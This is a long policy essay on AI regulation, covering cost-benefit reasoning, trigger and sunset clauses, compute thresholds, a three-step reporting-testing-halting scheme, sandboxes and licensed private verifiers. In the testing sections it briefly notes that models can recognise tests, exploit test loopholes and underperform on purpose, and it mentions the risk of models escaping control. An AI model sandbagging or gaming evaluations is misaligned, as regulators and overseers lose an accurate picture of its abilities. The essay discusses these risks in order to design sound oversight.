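Their advice on state laws responds to a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If it had passed, the country could have lost its state rules without gaining federal ones.

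### Whether preparation is worth the money

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on measures like these. They say even a 5% chance that the money helps would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

A measure with a 5% chance of producing a benefit is worth buying if that benefit would be more than 20 times the measure's cost. A $1 billion testing programme is therefore worth buying if its possible benefit is over $20 billion. For the programme's expected benefit to be a thousand times its cost, the possible benefit would have to be $20 trillion.

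B is only the improvement that the programme itself makes. Suppose a good transition to advanced AI would be worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and a successful testing programme would close a thousandth of that gap. B is then $100 billion, and the expected benefit is 5% of that, or $5 billion. The programme is worth funding only if it costs less than $5 billion, which still supports spending far more than the $100 million a year that one bill would authorise for CAISI.

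The calculation also leaves out the harm a measure could do. If the testing programme came with a power to stop releases, a president might use that power against a critic. Tests can also give false reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A company might then release a model that it would have held back if the model had not passed.

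| Effect of the programme | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of a $100 billion benefit | +$5 billion |
| Cost | −$1 billion |
| 2% chance that misuse does $150 billion of harm | −$3 billion |
| 1% chance that a false pass leads to a $200 billion accident | −$2 billion |
| Total | −$1 billion |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small chance of harm can cancel out a small chance of benefit. Because Winter and Bullock take the danger of misuse seriously, they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Most of the measures they do recommend would be hard to abuse. A president could do little harm with a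 well-staffed testing office compared with the power to close a company.

A more serious omission is the cost of waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause $500 billion of damage, and that strict rules would prevent it but cost $20 billion in lost innovation. A government could adopt the rules now, or it could spend $1 billion on preparation and adopt them only if it saw the danger coming.

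| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Strict rules now | $20 billion |
| Prepare first, with a 90% chance of seeing a real danger in time | $7.8 billion |
| Prepare first, with a 50% chance of seeing a real danger in time | $27 billion |

In this example, preparing first is the better choice only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 65%. Supporters of radical optionality and supporters of immediate rules should disagree mainly about this chance, and neither side has a good estimate of it.

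Governments that want to regulate later need to pass some legislation now, because they may have little warning of a danger. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the abilities of the best models reach models that run on a personal computer in less than a year. Congress would struggle to pass a law in that time, so even an excellent testing office could detect a danger that it had no power to stop.

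### Laws that adjust

Legislators can write a law that changes without a new act. Trigger clauses can start its duties, and sunset clauses can end them. A delegated power lets an agency fill in or update part of the law, and a scheduled review requires someone to examine the law at fixed intervals.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes using triggers widely. He wants legislatures to agree now on responses to many possible effects of AI, arranged like a decision tree. If AI destroyed jobs, the law would bring in extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If it created jobs, the law would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Some responses would work on a sliding scale, with taxes on the wealthy rising with inequality. The law would also restrict children's access to AI if research showed that it harmed their education,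 or give schools more money for AI if it helped children learn.

Skladany argues that companies would benefit too, because they would know in advance how the law would respond. Several AI companies have already made if-then pledges, promising safeguards once a model has certain abilities. Skladany considers these pledges insufficient because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide how much safety is enough.

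Under his plan, legislators wouldn't have to predict which effects will occur, but they would still have to predict which response would suit each one and identify the cause. Employment can fall because of AI, a recession or a trade war, and a universal wage is an odd response to a brief recession. Triggers should therefore work best where officials can measure the condition directly and a mistaken response would do little damage. Longer unemployment benefits meet these criteria more easily than a new tax system does.

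The EU recently considered using a trigger to start part of its AI Act, but chose fixed dates instead. The Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes how the European Commission proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, depending on the type of system, and no later than set backstop dates.

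The trigger would have spared companies from obeying rules that nobody had yet explained, but it would also have let slow standards-writers delay the public's protection. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, EU data protection bodies warned against making the main duties depend too heavily on the timing of standards. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states settled on December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside other products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* reports that the negotiators wanted clarity and predictability. The backstop dates are the part of the Commission's plan most worth copying, because they stop anyone from delaying a law forever by never meeting its condition.

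Delegated powers help when the facts behind a definition change. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that if the bill had become law, California would have needed another bill to correct the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have updated it much sooner.

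An agency can update only what the legislature allows. The EU's AI Office has wide discretion over which models count as posing "systemic risk", but it can't change the Act's focus on models instead of companies, even though it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Delegation also moves decisions away from elected politicians, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress can delegate. A sensible compromise would let an agency change a threshold or a test, while Congress kept control of the penalties and of any power to stop a model.

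### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Many AI rules set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three such regimes. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and Britain's non-statutory approach uses similar benchmarks. None of the three imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training.

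That omission matters because a model can do better on a hard problem if it has more computing power while answering, which lets it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computing power at the time of use improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase during training.

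If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times the usual computing power to answer a question, it performs as if its developer had trained it with 10²⁶·⁸ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The extra computing power amounts to four tenfold increases, which are equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute. The model then matches models well above both the EU and the old American thresholds, although its training compute hasn't changed.

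The 0.7 is an average of estimates between 0.5 and 1, so the true equivalent could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Many methods also stop helping beyond a certain amount of computing power. Ord notes that developers have been raising that limit quickly, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as its smallest reasoning model. The expense limits how many people can use a model this way, but a criminal group or a hostile state may need it for only a few tasks.

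Better training methods can also let a more capable model fall below a compute threshold. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This was possible because new techniques for the later stages of training let developers cut the computing power used in the earlier, more compute-intensive stage about tenfold for the same performance. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next major model to use more computing power again, so training compute still gives some indication of a model's capability.

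A law could also count the computing power used when a system runs, but that is harder to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that several organisations might run parts of the same agent without knowing about each other. An agent might also look up an answer that another system had used enormous computing power to produce. Ord raises a more basic difficulty. Unlike a training threshold, which identifies dangerous models, a threshold on use would have to identify dangerous uses, and a developer can't know these in advance.

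He suggests keeping the ordinary threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover many more models and be harder to apply. It is still a reasonable way to decide which developers must fill in a form, but a bad basis for banning a product as too dangerous to sell. Ansari likewise treats training compute as a useful first screen that isn't enough on its own.

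### From reporting to testing to halting

Suppose Congress passed a law with three steps. Ord's two thresholds would determine who must report, and the results of those reports would determine who must submit to government testing. A judge could stop a release only if there were evidence of imminent harm.

| Duty | What switches it on |
|---|---|
| Report training, security and test results to CAISI | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²⁴ if the developer trained the model to benefit from long reasoning |
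| Let CAISI test the model before release | The model breaks into at least 40% of a standard set of simulated computer networks, at any computing budget a customer could buy |
| Halt the release for up to 90 days | A judge finds an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage |

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a twentieth of the main threshold, but the company must still report because it has trained the model to reason at length. Its report shows that the model breaks into 10% of the simulated networks with ordinary computing power and 45% with a thousand times as much, so the testing duty applies. If the law had considered only ordinary use, the model would have gone on sale without a government test.

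CAISI's testers find that the model can disable the safety controls of a simulated water plant, and that a user can bypass the model's safeguards in an afternoon. They report this to the Commerce Department, which asks a judge to halt the release.

The halting step resembles one in a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk, limited to risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to halt the model.

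Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that other safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic promised changes.

Some of the criticism of the word "imminent" is fair. If a model had a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, twenty times the threshold, but a judge might reasonably say that a 1% risk isn't imminent. A better test would multiply the size of the harm by its probability. The law would also need a short automatic pause while the judge decided, since a company could otherwise release the model before the hearing.

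The testing step could also understate what a model can do, because a developer could train its model to do badly on the standard networks, or the model could recognise the test and underperform. CAISI should therefore be able to replace the networks without asking Congress, and to test some models at random even when their reports look harmless. It would also need the power to raise the 40% mark, because a model that carries out a certain kind of attack no longer needs special treatment once ordinary companies can defend themselves against that attack.

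### Whether sunset clauses lead to real review

Congress might grant the power to halt a model only if that power expired after, say, five years. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that laws with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. A sunset clause reassures opponents that they will get another chance to object, but it doesn't ensure that the second debate will be a good one.

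Legislatures have a poor record of reviewing emergency laws before renewing them. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the Act several times with very little evaluation. In Britain, only 13 members of Parliament attended the first debate on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which let ministers impose restrictions on terrorism suspects. A committee spent 32 minutes deciding whether to extend a later terrorism law for five years.

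The pandemic produced similar results. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and a vote every six months, yet the first six-month debate lasted just over an hour and a half. The government published a report every two months, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the reports contained minimal detail and didn't examine how the powers had affected people's rights. A sunset clause can even weaken the original debate, because legislators who expect a review later may be less careful the first time.

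*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary laws it examined from Israel's parliament did expire. Temporary laws grew from about 3% of all new laws in the first parliament to 15% in the nineteenth. But a law can expire without anyone checking whether it worked, and the findings challenged the idea that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and learn.

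Many American states have tried to require regular reviews of agencies and laws. An agency or law typically comes up for renewal every four to twelve years, after legislative staff or state auditors have examined it (Baugus and Bose 2015). Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews probably removed some useless agencies, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to pass. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 12 states had given up on reviews because of their cost, heavy lobbying and other problems.

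Cicero Institute's *New Research* is much more favourable. It reports a study by one of the institute's own researchers that associates sunset reviews of agencies with a 27% to 60% rise in a state's economic output per person over time. An effect that large would make sunset reviews among the most successful economic policies ever tried, so other differences between states with and without them probably explain most of the rise.

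Molloy and colleagues conclude that a sunset clause works only as well as the review attached to it. The law should specify what expires and when, and what the legislature must consider before renewing it. An independent reviewer could report to the legislature before the vote. For AI, the reviews would have to come much more often than every four years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends reviewing AI rules every three or six months. That schedule would suit an agency's tests and thresholds better than an act of Congress.

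The terrorism cases may also be a poor guide to how an AI law would fail. Governments wanted to keep those powers, so renewal was easy. Frontier developers might want the government to lose its power to halt their models, and under a sunset clause that power would expire if they could prevent a renewal vote. In the Senate, 41 members could usually block such a vote. Congress could reduce this danger by guaranteeing a simple-majority vote on renewal. It should also leave the reporting duty without an expiry date, because the reviewer would need those reports to judge whether the power to halt was still necessary.

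## The case for supervised trials and licensed private regulators

A sunset clause lets legislators learn from a law after they have passed it. Supporters of shared regulation want legislators to start learning earlier, through regulatory sandboxes. They also want regulatory markets, in which licensed private companies compete to do part of the government's work.

### How a sandbox works

Suppose a start-up builds an AI system that renews routine prescriptions, in a state where only a doctor may do so. Ordinarily the start-up would have to persuade the legislature to change the law before it had any evidence from real patients. In a sandbox, it would go through four stages:

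1. The start-up applies, and officials decide whether the product is new, useful and safe enough to try.
2. Officials agree not to enforce the doctors-only rule against the start-up for a year, provided that it treats no more than 500 patients and renews only blood pressure pills.
3. The start-up reports its errors every month, and a doctor reviews a sample of its decisions.
4. At the end, the start-up applies for permanent permission or withdraws the product, and officials consider whether the rule itself should change.

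The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates much of British finance, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The FCA looks for firms that need its help and have a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and explains the rules. The firm then tests its product on a limited market for six months, submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorisation. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied to the first five groups.

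Other governments copied the idea quickly. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

### Whether the British sandbox helped firms

The FCA chose sandbox firms it thought promising, so simply comparing them with other start-ups would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in when firms entered the sandbox. A firm that entered in November 2016 and one that entered in July 2018 both satisfied the FCA, but during 2017 only the earlier one had the benefit of the sandbox.

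They applied this comparison to 56 firms between 2014 and mid-2019. After entry, a firm's chance of raising capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% over the 6.1% average. The amount it raised went up by about 15%, or $700,000 for the average deal. Most of the effect came in the first year, and it had faded after about two years.

The two percentages look inconsistent, because a firm that made deals 50% more often at the same average size would raise 50% more money. Cornelli and colleagues used logarithms to calculate the 15% figure, and because zero has no logarithm, they added 1 to every quarterly total. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so the 15% figure depends partly on whether the totals are in dollars or thousands of dollars, and the change in probability is more reliable.

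Cornelli and colleagues also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against 60% of the others. Sandbox firms' chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter roughly doubled after entry, from 0.8% to 1.6%. Patent offices often take years to decide, so some of these patents probably came from work the firms did before entering, which makes the increase weaker evidence of new invention.

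The funding gains were larger for young and small firms, and among foreign and first-time investors. They were smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This pattern suggests that the sandbox reassured investors who found a firm hard to judge, and made the rules easier for inexperienced founders to understand.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five groups and found less benefit. They matched each sandbox start-up with another founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for their matches, and had about twice as many employees. But they did no better after entering the sandbox than before and, if anything, raised money slightly less often. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox does little to improve firms and mainly takes in good ones, either because better firms apply or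 because the FCA picks them.

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entering the sandbox reduced a firm's chance of raising capital by 1.4 percentage points, but with only 38 firms in the sandbox, the margin of error was about 7 points either way. Cornelli and colleagues found an increase of 3.1 points, which is well within that range. Some of the benefit could also come from selection, since investors may treat the FCA's acceptance as a sign of quality.

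Hellmann and colleagues found signs that other firms gained too. In the industries that sandbox firms came from, more start-ups appeared two to three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, and more of them raised money a year after. The researchers suggest that rivals copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, the FCA agreed that customers of an early crowdfunding platform could certify themselves as investors by completing online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms knew they could probably do the same. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for effects in every quarter from a year before entry to a year after, and only a few of the results were statistically significant.

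Neither study measured whether customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or competition, and that the FCA did not insure customers against losses from sandbox products. A firm can attract investors, survive and win patents while overcharging its customers. To find out whether customers benefited, researchers would need to compare complaints and losses per customer at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

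They also didn't measure whether the regulator learned anything, although this is the main reason for a government to run a trial instead of just giving start-ups money. Companies in a sandbox could succeed without the regulator updating any outdated rules. A better test would be how many rules the FCA changed because of what it saw, or whether it handled later products of the same kind faster.

### Sandboxes for AI

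The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for any damage it causes. In the United States, Utah has let companies negotiate temporary relief from its AI rules since 2024. In January 2026, Texas began letting approved companies test AI systems for up to three years without some of the licences they would otherwise need.

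A sandbox is useful only if there is a rule to relax. The prescription start-up faces an old licensing law, so it gains a lot from a waiver. A frontier developer in the United States faces few binding safety rules, so it gains little by letting officials supervise it. A sandbox also limits harm by limiting the number of customers, which doesn't help if a single user could make a biological weapon or the model could escape. AI sandboxes are therefore much better suited to medicine, finance and other regulated services than to the most dangerous models.

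Kevin Frazier, who proposed targeted, temporary statutes with Dickinson, makes a more ambitious case in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*. He thinks companies are better places to test policies than the states, which Americans like to call "laboratories of democracy" because each can try out a policy for the others to copy. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and it can measure the effects of a new policy and change it without a public comment period. States often fail to review their laws or repeal the ones that don't work.

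Frazier also worries about states that regulate beyond their borders. Ohioans can't vote out Californian legislators, but they can take their business to another company. Even small legal costs matter to a young firm. He says the lawyers' fees for updating a privacy policy can take up about a tenth of a start-up's monthly budget.

He admits that his argument depends on a competitive market, since customers need alternatives. He also concedes that companies may hide their results, especially when a safeguard works well for the public but badly for the business, which is why he favours sandboxes. A state could offer companies lighter penalties in return for their data, and ask different companies to test different privacy notices so that it could compare them.

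That exchange is a good reason to run sandboxes, because it gives officials knowledge they would struggle to get otherwise. It is a weaker reason to do without state laws, because outsiders such as the damaged hospital have no more say over a developer's policies than an Ohioan has over California's laws. Companies, like courts, also can't learn about catastrophes by trial and error.

### A market in regulators

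After a sandbox trial, officials still have to write the permanent rule. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give much of that job to private companies. They proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Governments struggle to turn a goal, such as preventing discrimination, into technical requirements for software. Industry bodies can write technical requirements, but nobody elected them to decide what counts as discrimination. In 2021, for example, the International Organization for Standardization published a report with statistical measures of bias in AI. Hadfield and Clark object that in the rest of the economy, such questions are settled by legislators, judges and juries, who answer to the public.

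For self-driving cars, their system would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as a maximum crash rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every carmaker must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which, and can switch.
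4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and enforces them, with fines if the government has authorised it to collect them. It might take driving data from every car and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour before it causes a crash.
5. The government audits the private regulators. If the cars under one of them crash too often, it can suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

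Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because all of them must achieve the same outcome. They add that the government might have to limit each regulator's market share. Otherwise, the government might depend on one regulator so heavily that it could not credibly threaten to revoke its licence.

Hadfield and Clark may be too pessimistic about governments' ability to write their own standards. They describe a Chinese standard for chatbots that requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A state-authorised body produced the standard quickly, although much of the purpose was to control political speech, and nobody yet knows how the standard affects the models' quality and cost.

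The most relevant example for frontier developers concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date after which every developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would license the testing companies. The standard would be "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to become better at making biological toxins, and the experts would keep revising what that standard meant.

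The difficulty with licensed private regulators is auditing them. Cars crash often enough that a government could tell within months which private regulator of cars was failing. But suppose a strict AI regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it reach 2%. The lax regulator would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Since the government couldn't compare the regulators' results, it would have to judge their methods. That requires technical expertise, and the scarcity of that expertise was a reason for creating the market.

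The private regulators might not know how to assess AI systems either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Competition might produce better tests, as Hadfield and Clark hope, but only if someone can tell which tests are better. The design is therefore much more convincing for self-driving cars and bank fraud than for frontier models.

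### Verification organizations in the bills

The independent verification organizations in this year's bills are a cautious version of the same idea. Under the July FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Commerce Department would license them. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, the corrections it would demand and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The government would have to revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the organization had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the organization had noticed the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy.

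These organizations would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. They would assess developers and prescribe corrections, while government lawyers would pursue the fines. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would also decide whether to approve each model, even when a verifier's report is favourable.

In another respect, the FRONTIER verifiers would have too much discretion. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments, not private bodies, to choose the outcome. But to apply the July bill's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a private organization might have to decide how much medical research would have to speed up to justify a slightly higher chance of a terrorist attack.

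The market would also be tiny, with perhaps five developers as clients. If three verifiers shared them as evenly as possible, any verifier that lost one would lose at least half its business.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer likens verification to "an independent crash test" and contrasts it with checking whether a company kept its own promises. The assessments in the July bill resemble an inspection of the carmaker's management more than a crash test, because they would cover a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and remedies.

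Several states have adopted parts of the design, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, but the developers write their own safety frameworks. California's measures call for standards for verification organizations and ban anyone from selling AI audits without registering with the state. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verifiers. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create such a licence, with an advisory council. A full regulatory market would need a rule like Illinois's that developers hire an outside auditor, a licence the state could revoke, and a safety outcome chosen by elected officials.

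*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, Harvard, 2025) proposes a variant in which government and industry set the standards together and a market of private firms handles audits and compliance. This would bring in more technical knowledge but would also give companies more influence over the standards they have to meet.

Some developers support outside checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI may simply want safer competitors. It may also prefer an auditor it can choose and pay to one the government employs.

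### Lessons from credit ratings and Boeing

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, to rate them. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so the banks needed high ratings. A bank could ask several agencies what rating they were likely to give, then hire a generous one. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

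Investors and taxpayers bore most of the losses. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, but both kept their official status and still dominate the business.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down, and FAA officials approved the aircraft without fully understanding what the software could do. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA. Delegation can work, and American flying had become extremely safe under a system that used a great deal of it, but it failed here partly because the officials knew too little to check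 the work.

| | Who pays the checker | Whether the client can switch | What a lax check costs the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The bank selling the bond | Yes, even before the agency publishes a rating | Little until years later |
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Boeing employs its own | Boeing pays if a plane crashes; a strict employee may annoy the boss |
| Hadfield and Clark's market | The company under regulation | Yes | Possibly its licence |
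| July FRONTIER Act | The developer | Yes, if several organizations get licences | Its licence, unless it had recommended an adequate remedy |

A regulatory market improves on Boeing's arrangement because the checker is a separate company. It is more like credit ratings, since the client pays the checker and can switch to another. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that reputation will keep verifiers honest because no developer wants one known to be slow or incompetent. This is true of incompetence, but a thorough verifier may well be slow, and a developer racing to release a model would have good reason to choose a faster one that asks fewer questions.

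The threat of losing a licence is a better safeguard, but governments may hesitate to carry it out. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Its collapse shows that lax checking can destroy the firm responsible. But it also reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, which made it harder to consider closing another. Closing a verifier would be harder still if there were only three for AI.

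Congress could weaken verifiers' incentive to please their clients by charging developers a levy and having the government assign each developer a verifier. It could also bar developers from changing verifiers before the end of a fixed term. Either rule would reduce the price competition that Hadfield and Clark want. The loss would be small for frontier AI, because a verifier's fee would be trivial compared with the billions of dollars these companies spend on development.

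### How to pay a regulator to be thorough

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study what would make private regulators do their job. In its model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to be careful or to rush. Good testing costs the regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest spends nothing and catches no unsafe companies.

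The most interesting case is the one where companies behave safely under a thorough regulator and take risks under a lax one. The regulator's profit then depends on how the government pays it. With a payment of 1.2 units per company, the results are:

| How the government pays | Profit if thorough | Profit if lax |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
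| A fee that the regulator loses if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A regulator paid a flat fee earns more by doing nothing. The rating agencies were in much the same position, since banks paid them whether or not their ratings were right. A bounty for catching violators also fails, because a thorough regulator frightens companies into behaving well, which leaves it with nobody to catch and no way to recover the cost of its tests. Only a fee that the regulator can lose, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", makes thoroughness profitable.

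Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copied whichever strategies earned the most. Bounties had a negligible effect on anyone's behaviour. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invested in good tests, and companies took fewer dangerous risks. However, regulators sometimes slowed companies down when the risk was too small to justify it. In the model, the regulatory market still balanced safety against excessive caution much better than direct government regulation did when nobody knew how large the risks were. A real government might do better or worse than the modelled one, but the result about bounties follows from simple arithmetic and is probably sound.

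The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule works like a vigilant incentive, since a verifier could lose its licence for missing a danger. It might also encourage defensive reports, in which a verifier protects itself by listing every weakness it can imagine and recommending a remedy for each. The developer and the government would then have to guess which weaknesses mattered.

A vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering what the regulator missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one miss in four, a lax regulator would keep 0.9 units on average, while a thorough one would earn 0.2. The payment would have to rise above 4 units before a thorough regulator earned more than a lax one. Losing a licence, and with it years of future fees, could be a large enough penalty, but officials would still have to catch the misses. CAISI would therefore need its own testers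 to re-examine a random sample of the models that private verifiers had passed.

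## How quickly governments have responded to new technology

Opponents of new AI laws expect officials to finish a rule only after the technology has changed. The July FRONTIER Act gave a new office 180 days to write its main regulations. Researchers can check which timeline is more realistic by looking at how long American agencies took to issue thousands of earlier rules. Their answers depend heavily on which rules they count and the date from which they measure.

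### How long American agencies take

Law professors have complained since about 1990 that federal rulemaking has ossified, and they mostly blame the requirements that judges, presidents and Congress have added. Most of the evidence came from case studies of individual rules. Researchers looking for delay tend to pick slow rules, so these studies couldn't show how common the problem was.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, used much larger samples. Their 2010 study covered 14,495 federal rules from the 1980s to 2006, according to *In Search of Slowness*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Agencies finished most of the rules well within two years of publishing the proposal. The Yackees also tested whether the procedures said to cause delay actually do, after allowing for factors such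 as deadlines and budgets. White House review was associated with faster rulemaking in most cases, and added delay only to a minority of rules that had already taken much longer than usual. The Yackees suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules the White House will see. Presidents may also take most interest in the rules they want quickly, in which case the review itself doesn't speed up rulemaking.

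*Testing the Ossification Thesis* examines the rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990. Yackee and Yackee compared those from before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification is supposed to have set in, and found that the average time from proposal to final rule hardly changed. Most of the 2,718 finished rules took less than a year.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that these results don't weaken the ossification thesis. He admits that he accepted the thesis long ago and isn't neutral. But he makes a good point about which rules matter. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, and he agrees that they finish the uncontroversial ones quickly. Only about 100 a year are "economically significant", which roughly means an economic effect of $100 million or more, so a sample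 of ordinary rules provides little evidence about them.

Pierce also objects that the Yackees measured time only from the proposal onward. A court may strike down a final rule if the proposal didn't foreshadow it, or if the agency failed to disclose a study it relied on. Agencies therefore do most of their work before they publish anything. Pierce cites a study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. If fear of the courts causes most of the delay before the proposal, the Yackees left out the period when that fear slows agencies most.

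Pierce goes too far when he applies the EPA's proportions to the Interior Department. By his arithmetic, a rule that took two years after its proposal must have taken more than seven years in total (2 × 5.5 / 1.5 ≈ 7.3). But the EPA rules were limits on toxic air pollution. Such limits are expensive and industry contests them, and Pierce himself says most rules are nothing like that.

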